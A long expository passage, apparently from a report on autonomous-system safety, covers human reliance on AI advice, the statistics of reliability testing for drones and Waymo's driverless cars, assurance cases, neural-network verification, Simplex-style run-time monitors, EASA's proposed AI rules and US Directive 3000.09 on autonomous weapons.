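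The disclaimer's success is also uncertain. The researchers tested the ratio twelve times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance. With twelve tests, one result at p = 0.04 could easily arise by chance, and this one is based on two logic questions. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

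In the jar task, leaving out the final calculation mostly made people less likely to use the advice. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. None of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers in either task.

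On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so it did not guard against mistakes. Highlighting may have failed partly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. For example, a model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities while giving a high probability to the words of a false conclusion. Software can now estimate uncertainty for whole steps of reasoning as well as for words, but *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) points out that researchers know little about how such detail affects users.

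Everyone in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, so it can't show the effect of answering first. In Fogliato's study of re-arrest predictions, answering first improved how much people relied on the advice, but not their choice of when to rely on it, perhaps because people who answer first defend their own answer as well as think about it.

### Cues that adapt to the user

A warning that appears only when someone relies too much or too little on a system should interrupt people less often and give them less reason to ignore it. Okamura and Yamada tested such warnings in a pothole-detection task. The warning appeared when a participant rejected the system's help while its accuracy was high, or used it while its accuracy was low. Participants who received these warnings did better than those who saw the system's performance continuously.

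This is among the more promising results, but it requires a system that can estimate its current accuracy. If the drone's software can detect that its accuracy in gusts has dropped to 55%, and that the operator's is 80%, it could hand her the controls instead of showing a cue. Adaptive cues are most useful when the software can estimate its own accuracy and the operator knows something that isn't available to the software, such as that a crew is working beneath the line.

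A human observer supplied much of this knowledge to the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built to detect overtrust during use. The observer labelled each intervention as good or bad for trustworthiness and rated its severity before the software sent the prompt to the language model. If the observer labelled a correction as good, the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose before anyone had seen whether the corrected answer was right. This labelling may partly explain the six cases in which corrections narrowed the gap.

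### Whether people and machines do better together

Most of these interventions are meant to make a team of person and machine outperform either one alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse than this on tasks that involved choosing between options, and better on tasks that involved creating something. The researchers found no clear sign that explanations or displays of confidence made a difference.

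Part of the shortfall may be a statistical effect. Suppose a pilot and a drone can each complete 80% of flights, and a researcher tests each on 20 flights. One will usually score higher by luck, and the better score will average about 85%. A team that also completes 80% then seems to do five points worse than its best member. The effect shrinks as experiments get larger, so it probably doesn't account for the whole result. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems much weaker than current ones.

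Better systems may not improve the comparison, though. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tended to beat both members when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If a future drone completes 95% of flights in any wind, an operator who completes 80% will lower the success rate by taking over, unless she can recognise the few flights on which the drone will fail. A company with such a drone would gain little from trying to adjust her trust during routine flights, and more from finding out what the failed flights have in common.

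## What testing can show about reliability

An operator's decision to send a drone behind a ridge depends on the drone's chance of success. The obvious way for her company to estimate that chance is to run test flights. These quickly reveal an unreliable drone, but a reliable one rarely fails, so the company needs a great many flights to find out how reliable it is.

### Flights without a failure

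Suppose the company wants to show that a drone crashes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. If every flight has the same chance p of ending in a crash, and no flight affects another, the chance of n flights in a row without a crash is (1 − p)^n. A drone that crashes on exactly 1 in 1,000 flights gets through 100 flights safely about 90% of the time, so 100 clean flights are almost no evidence against that rate. It gets through 2,995 only 5% of the time, which by convention is rare enough to rule the rate out at 95% confidence:

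(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the answer is close to 3/p, so the company has to fly for about as long as an unacceptable drone would take, on average, to crash three times.

The 95% means that a drone that crashes on 1 in 1,000 flights or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a drone is good once it has passed also depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand. Some good drones will fail the test. One that crashes on only 1 in 10,000 flights has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 2,995. If the test allowed one crash, fewer good drones would fail, but it would need about 4,740 flights.

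### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same formula to driverless cars, counting miles instead of flights. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

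Measuring the death rate takes more driving than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to count about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, the estimate would take even longer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need more than test-driving to show that the cars were safe enough before putting them on sale.

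Aviation has a much stricter target, commonly no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software, and that two apparent shortcuts do not help.

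One shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models still require far too much testing. The second shortcut is to run two separately written programs, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program on its own would take about 300,000 hours. But if 1% of the first program's failures come from situations that also make the second fail, both fail once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Experiments cannot justify assuming independence at this level, because engineers would have to run the pair long enough to measure how rarely both fail, which again takes three billion hours.

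Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot demonstrate such levels. A clean record proves little by itself. Someone who considers all failure rates equally plausible, and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

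### When the assumptions fail

The formula makes three assumptions, each easy to violate: that flights are independent, that test conditions match conditions of use, and that the drone stays the same.

A company that makes 30 flights a day for 100 days has 3,000 flights, but if the weather decides whether a day's flights succeed, it has run only 100 independent trials. If all 100 days go well, the company can rule out only that more than about 3% of days are bad. If every flight fails on a bad day, the crash rate could be as high as 3%, which is 30 times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the company would get by counting each flight as a separate trial.

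Now suppose the drone crashes on 1 in 10,000 flights in calm air and 1 in 100 in gusts. If only 1% of the test flights are in gusts, it has a 55% chance of completing all 2,995 without a crash. If half of its flights in service are in gusts, it will crash on about 1 in 200 flights. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016), a mailing-list reply, makes this point about the RAND figures. Another engineer had calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show a crash rate as good as that of human drivers, and Thomas added that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

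Software updates are the hardest problem because companies make them so often. Say the drone completes 2,995 clean flights, receives an update, and then completes 100 more. If the update cannot have made the drone worse, the company can count all 3,095 flights. If it could have changed anything, only the last 100 count, and they rule out only crash rates above about 3%. The company cannot tell from the flight log which case applies, so it needs other evidence, such as an analysis of which functions the update could affect.

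Restarting the count after each update is cautious, but it can also mislead. Suppose the drone crashes on 1 in 1,000 flights, and the company installs a fix and restarts the count after every crash. If none of the fixes helps, each attempt still has a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 clean flights. The company is more likely than not to get its clean run within 14 attempts, so an outsider also needs to know about the abandoned attempts.

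Engineers expect most updates to help. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars. A trend like this helps show whether development is going well, but it is weaker evidence about the next update, which may introduce a new fault.

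### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Zhao and colleagues also objected that earlier calculations ignored everything engineers know from designing and checking a car before its road test. Bayesian methods can combine that knowledge with the test results, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible crash rate. Few engineers have such detailed beliefs, and a distribution chosen for mathematical convenience may give low crash rates more probability than the engineers would.

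Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. An engineer might say only that she is 90% sure the drone crashes on at most 1 in 10,000 flights. The method then considers every set of beliefs compatible with that statement, and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the drone. For a run without crashes, the worst case is easy to find. If the drone is good, it is only just good, with a crash rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. If it is bad, it is only just over the company's limit of 1 in 1,000, because a drone slightly over the limit is the hardest to catch. With prior confidence c, good rate g and limit b, the confidence after n clean flights is at least

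c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n]

| Prior confidence that the drone crashes on at most 1 in 10,000 flights | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence that it is within 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Even at 50%, the engineer ends with a stronger claim than the simple formula allows, because her 95% is a probability about this particular drone. If someone is 90% sure that autonomous cars cause at most a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, that person would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

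In the last row of the table, an engineer who starts out 95% sure needs no flights at all. The obvious objection is that most of the work may then be in justifying the prior. That evidence has to come from design and verification, and engineers can set it out in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, one of the researchers behind this approach conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Later work has extended the reasoning to changes in a car or its use.

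In the worst case, a single crash also leaves the engineer with no confidence that the drone crashes on at most 1 in 10,000 flights. Being 90% sure of that beforehand is compatible with being 90% sure that the drone never crashes, which one crash disproves. She can prevent this by also stating a limit on how reliable the drone could be, such as one crash in a million flights.

### Simulated miles and difficult flights

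Simulation lets developers test autonomous vehicles over far more miles than they could drive on roads. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Engineers can also use simulated crashes to find where the software goes wrong without hurting anyone.

Simulation is especially good at finding bad software. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, a driving program, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Simulator error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, the simulator gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test left out crashes that begin when a camera fails to detect a pedestrian. A low crash rate in this test would therefore have been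 much weaker evidence about the planner's safety than the high rate was.

Testing difficult cases on purpose also reduces the number of flights needed. A run of 300 flights in strong gusts without a crash rules out a crash rate above 1% in those conditions. If strong gusts occur on 1% of flights, they then add at most 1 in 10,000 to the drone's overall crash rate. The company would need about 30,000 ordinary flights to encounter strong gusts 300 times by chance. But it has to know how common strong gusts are, and it learns nothing about hazards it did not think to test.

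Waymo used difficult cases in this way when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but such reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had. They might well include nothing like the 2023 crash in which a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

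### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock's fleet of a hundred test cars would be small today. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records of crashes involving human drivers on similar streets, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

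The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would not, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

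| Analysis and outcome | Driverless cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo: airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| IIHS: crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| IIHS: non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

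The intervals for Waymo are approximated from its crash counts and do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The IIHS analysis is independent, but its data are not entirely independent, because Waymo files the crash reports and publishes the mileage.

These intervals account only for chance, and most of the dispute is about the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use and added an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's own San Francisco rate is 0.67, about half the human rate even in a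 deliberately unfavourable comparison with the lower figure. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but reversing it would take a much larger error.

Another complaint is that the average driver is too easy to beat, as the title of Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the older cars in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers overall. Comparing it with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. A city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis has good reason to use the average, since those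 are the drivers already on its streets. A careful driver deciding whether to take one should want the stricter comparison.

Empty cars also affect the injury figures, because they have no occupants who could be hurt. Almost half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty Waymo, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half of all its miles are empty, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still well below 3.77. The airbag figures are also reassuring, because a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

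Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has a different objection, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). He thinks company dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. A low injury rate does not rule out other problems, such as stopped taxis blocking fire engines.

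The mileage is enough to conclude that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in the areas where they have operated, but not that they have a lower death rate. The 271 million miles almost match the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate also includes deaths that a driver did not cause. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

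The conclusion also depends on the benchmark. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about six, and showing an improvement at 95% confidence would require no more than one. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

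Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, so its record describes an average of past versions. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 17 million a month. A release used by the whole fleet for a month would have about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, so a large increase would probably show. At the national human rate, the expected number of deaths in that month would be only 0.2, so the company could not tell from deaths alone that a release was twice as dangerous. Waymo acknowledges that its evidence for a new release has to come from the checks it makes before release.

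The record also can't be extended far beyond the places where it was collected. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. In Austin, the IIHS study found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', but that rate is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, far too few to show a difference either way.

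Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies. Those companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to, so outsiders cannot carry out even the simplest calculation above for their cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) could include these companies only by comparing the types of crash their cars have, which does not show how often the cars crash.

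## Safety arguments, proofs, run-time monitors and certification

A power company that updates its drone's software every month will never fly one version long enough to measure how rarely it crashes. Its engineers need other reasons to trust a new version before they send it behind a ridge. They can write out an argument that the drone is safe and look for holes in it. They can also prove that small parts of the software always behave as intended, and use a small, proven part to monitor a large, unproven one. A regulator may then have to decide whether this is enough.

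### An assurance case for the drone

Engineers build an assurance case by dividing one broad safety claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. The broad claim might be that the drone is acceptably safe when inspecting the northern line out of its operator's sight, in daylight and in wind of up to 12 metres per second. The argument covers only these operating conditions, so it does not support a flight at night.

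| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone stays at least 5 metres from the conductors | Test flights in measured wind, and a proof about the braking software |
| It turns back with enough charge to get home | Battery tests, and logs of 400 flights |
| If it leaves its operating conditions, it detects this and lands safely | Trials in which engineers cause faults on purpose |
| The engineers have found the hazards that matter | A hazard analysis, and accident reports on similar drones |

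The last sub-claim is the hardest to support. The other three could all be true of a drone that ices up on its first winter flight because no one had identified icing as a hazard.

A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. Suppose the drone needs 30% of its charge to get home from the far end of the line, and turns back when its gauge shows 40%. A technician points out that the gauge reads high in the cold, and that the engineers tested the battery in a heated workshop. If the gauge reads 5 points high, the drone turns back with 35% and gets home, but if it reads 15 points high, the drone turns back with only 25% and runs out of charge on the way. If the 400 flight logs all date from summer, they don't show how large the error is in the cold.

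The engineers could test the gauge in a cold chamber, make the drone turn back at 50%, or forbid flights below 10°C. The last option has no drawback until an ice storm grounds the helicopters and the company needs the drone most. If they do none of these, they should keep the doubt in the written case, where whoever approves the flight will read it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around safety cases. Phil Koopman was its principal author. A company that follows the standard has to write a safety case, work through long lists of hazards and common reasoning errors, and have an independent assessor examine the result. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design. The company also has to choose measurements that would expose a false assumption once the product is in use. For the drone, one such measurement is the battery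 charge left on landing. If the safety case implies about 10% and January's logs show 4%, something in the argument is wrong, even though no drone has crashed yet.

Two methods from the University of York give engineers more help with the safety argument itself. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is for components that learn from data. Engineers start with what the whole machine needs from the component, turn this into testable requirements, and then justify the training data, the training, the checks on the finished model and its installation in the machine. For the drone that recognised strong wind only by bent trees, someone using AMLAS would have had to argue that the training images represented the places where it would fly, and would probably have noticed that they included no treeless moorland.

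The companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole machine in its surroundings. It has a separate stage for what happens when the machine leaves its operating conditions. This matters for drones, which can meet a gust of 15 metres per second when the forecast was 10.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who are told to show that a drone is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be dangerous, and complained that hardly anyone had studied whether safety cases work.

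The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her view. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shortly after its safety case was completed, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the danger. Those who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway, and they left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved.

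Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers must look explicitly for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a method on this idea, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers eliminate its defeaters. The method at least records the doubts, but engineers can still choose doubts that are easy to resolve. A team that lists twenty trivial doubts and resolves nineteen will appear to have done better than a team that lists two serious ones and resolves one.

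The same goes for Leveson's alternative, since an engineer who wants the drone to fly can also stop a hazard analysis early. Who looks for faults probably matters more than which document they fill in. The technician who knew about the gauge had no stake in the battery tests. A company can get more such criticism by giving the job to people whose reputation depends on finding faults and letting them delay the launch.

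### What a proof covers

A test flight tries one combination of wind, distance and speed. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that software behaves as specified for every combination within a stated range. Here is a toy network that decides how fast the drone may approach a conductor *d* metres away:

speed = 0.5 × max(0, d − 5) − 0.2 × max(0, d − 8)

The engineers want to show that the speed never exceeds 2.2 metres per second when the drone is between 5 and 10 metres away. A rough method takes the largest value of the first term (2.5), subtracts the smallest value of the second (0), and concludes that the speed is at most 2.5, which is not enough to prove the limit of 2.2. But the two extremes can't occur together, because the first term is largest at 10 metres, where the second subtracts 0.4.

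So the engineers split the range at 8 metres. Below 8, the second term is zero and the speed is at most 1.5. Above 8, the formula simplifies to 0.3d − 0.9, which is at most 2.1. The network therefore obeys the limit at every distance in the range, including untested ones.

Many neural networks consist largely of "max" terms like these, and each one can double the number of pieces to examine. A network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 pieces, too many to check one by one. Verification tools therefore use rough bounds to rule out large groups of pieces at once, and split a group only where the bound fails.

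In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of this size, which were prototypes for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can now verify some networks with millions of parameters, though no tool can verify every network of that size.

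The size of the network matters less than which properties engineers can state mathematically. For a camera network, they typically check whether its answer for one particular photograph would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than, say, 1%. They can't check in the same way whether it recognises conductors in fog, because nobody has defined mathematically which arrays of pixels show conductors in fog. Proofs therefore help most with components that receive a few measured quantities, and least with those that interpret images, where learning is most useful.

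Every proof also relies on a model of the world. If the engineers assume gusts of at most 12 metres per second and a gust of 15 arrives, the drone can hit the conductor even though the proof contains no error. Proofs about ordinary software also need assumptions about the hardware. The operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, has been proved to do what its specification requires, provided the processor works as described. In a DARPA project, attackers who already controlled one part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer could not gain access to the rest, because seL4 kept the parts separate. The proof was valuable because the verified kernel protected the flight controls from unverified software.

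### Handing control to something simpler

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to control. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The drone carries a complex controller that flies well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple fallback that flies worse but that engineers can. A monitor chooses between them many times a minute:

1. The complex controller proposes its next command.
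2. The monitor calculates every position and speed the drone could reach before the next check, given the worst wind in its model.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still recover from all of them.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. Once the drone is well clear of danger, the complex controller may fly again.

The method depends on the third step. Suppose a drone is approaching a conductor at 4 metres per second and must stay 5 metres away. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop. If the monitor triggered braking only at 5 metres, the drone would stop 1 metre from the conductor. If a gust also halved the braking, the drone would need 8 metres to stop and would hit the conductor.

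The monitor has to act earlier, because the complex controller might accelerate towards the conductor until the next check. Let *v* be the speed, *T* the time between checks, *A* the greatest acceleration and *B* the braking. The command is safe to allow if the distance is at least

5 + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

The second and third terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the distance needed to stop afterwards. With checks every half-second and *A* and *B* both 2, a drone moving at 4 metres per second must be at least 13.5 metres away. If the drone starts in a position from which the fallback can recover, and the monitor blocks every command that could take it out of that set of positions, the fallback can recover throughout the flight. This is true however badly the complex controller behaves, so engineers can rely on the limit without understanding that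 controller.

More cautious assumptions limit what the drone can do. To photograph an insulator from 8 metres, it can approach at no more than about 1.7 metres per second. If the engineers allow for gusts that halve its braking, the limit falls to about 1.1 metres per second, and the inspection takes longer. A monitor that assumed much worse wind would prevent the drone from taking close photographs at all.

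ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017, sets out a run-time monitoring arrangement for aircraft. It separates the complex function from the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, and adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. The manufacturer must develop the protective parts to the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety demands, but can then use a complex function that would never meet that level.

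### Monitors in flight

The F-16's ground collision system, which pilots came to trust as word of its rescues spread, works on the same principle, except that the controller it guards against is the pilot. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if it automatically rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. In 2016 *Aviation Week* published cockpit footage of one rescue. A student pilot passed out in a turn at about 8.3 times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a steep dive. The system took over at about 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the pilot survived. At that speed a jet travels about 335 metres a second, so a slightly late prediction would have been useless.

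The system's designers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way and to prevent collisions. Staying out of the pilot's way ranked above preventing collisions because pilots would have wanted to switch the system off if it interrupted low flying, which would have left them without its protection.

In a newer trial, part of the DARPA programme Air Combat Evolution, software trained by machine learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Exceeding the aircraft's limits could disengage the software, and safety pilots were on board. DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, and that the pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

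The trial is weak evidence of reliability, since even 21 flawless flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight. But the number of changes is impressive, because the team could hardly have made so many in so few flights if it had needed to establish the safety of each version separately. It could work this fast because the protection around the software stayed in place. The trial is less informative about automatic fallbacks, because the last line of defence was a pilot, which the drone behind the ridge doesn't have.

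### When the monitor has the same wrong information

The calculation for the conductor assumes that the monitor's distance reading is accurate. Suppose the reading comes from the same camera software that the complex controller uses, and that in low sun this software overestimates distance by 5 metres. The monitor allows the drone to fly at 4 metres per second until the reading drops to 13.5 metres. The true distance is then 8.5 metres, which is the drone's worst-case stopping distance, so the drone can reach the conductor even though the calculations are correct and the proof that the fallback works is valid. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* failed to sound for much the same reason.

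The obvious remedy is to add a separate sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, which would not share the camera's trouble with low sun. The input manager could then switch to the fallback whenever the two sensors disagreed by more than a metre. This helps against any fault that affects only one sensor. Dense fog can affect both, so the engineers still have to ask what causes of failure the sensors share, much as Butler and Finelli did with pairs of programs. If they can't find independent sensors for some condition, they can exclude that condition from the operating conditions, provided the drone can reliably detect it.

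The fallback also has to be safe where the drone uses it. Hovering works only while the battery lasts, and landing is a poor choice above a motorway. A monitor also enforces only the limits it is given. If the complex controller photographs the wrong side of every insulator without breaking those limits, the monitor will not intervene, and the drone will return undamaged with useless pictures.

### European rules for aviation

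Aviation regulators traditionally expect engineers to trace each requirement for critical software to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network has no line of code that contains the rule for recognising an insulator, so its makers need another way to show that it is fit to fly.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, along with ways for a company to show that it meets them, in NPA 2025-07. The agency published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and gave the industry three months to comment. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that it covers human factors and ethics as well as the assurance of the AI itself.

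The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these requirements apply to aircraft makers only through EU aviation rules, so the agency has to adapt them for aviation.

Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* described a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. A proposed amendment isn't binding until the authorities adopt it. For now, a drone maker can use the specifications as a guide to what the agency is likely to want, but can't obtain approval simply by meeting them.

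The framework may not cover the power company's drone. EASA's terms of reference base the framework on earlier guidance for "Level 1 and 2" machine learning. Level 1 software assists a person, and Level 2 software works with a person as part of a team. EASA reserves Level 3 for more advanced automation, in which the system decides and acts largely by itself. A drone that recommends turning back would fit Level 1, but one that turns back on its own, with no radio link to its operator, seems much closer to Level 3.

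### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is one of the few official texts that set out, step by step, what an organisation must do before it lets a machine choose whom or what to attack. It doesn't apply to unarmed drones, even those a private company operates for the army.

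The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or a specific group of targets. A missile that an operator sends against one formation of tanks can be semi-autonomous, but a missile that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model selects its own targets.

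The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from senior officials twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
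| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests of the weapon, its controls and its training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | The tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | The protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes in surroundings, data and use |
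| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the two reviews in urgent cases.

Several of these requirements match the engineering methods above. For example, the directive sets a run-time limit with a fallback by requiring the weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator before continuing. The directive also covers updates, which make simple flight counting inadequate. Engineers must test any change made after the first operational tests to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. If a change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings,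 targets or expected countermeasures takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

The directive sets no numerical thresholds. It requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" and failures to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Weighing failures against mission objectives is sensible, because a weapon that never fires would avoid unintended targets but be useless. Without a numerical threshold, though, two reviewers could read the same test report, disagree about whether one wrong target in 1,000 is acceptable, and both follow the directive. The directive does make an official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

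Outsiders can't easily check how strictly the reviewers apply these words. Nine months after the 2023 revision took effect, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not disclose which weapons had gone through review.

### A revision under way

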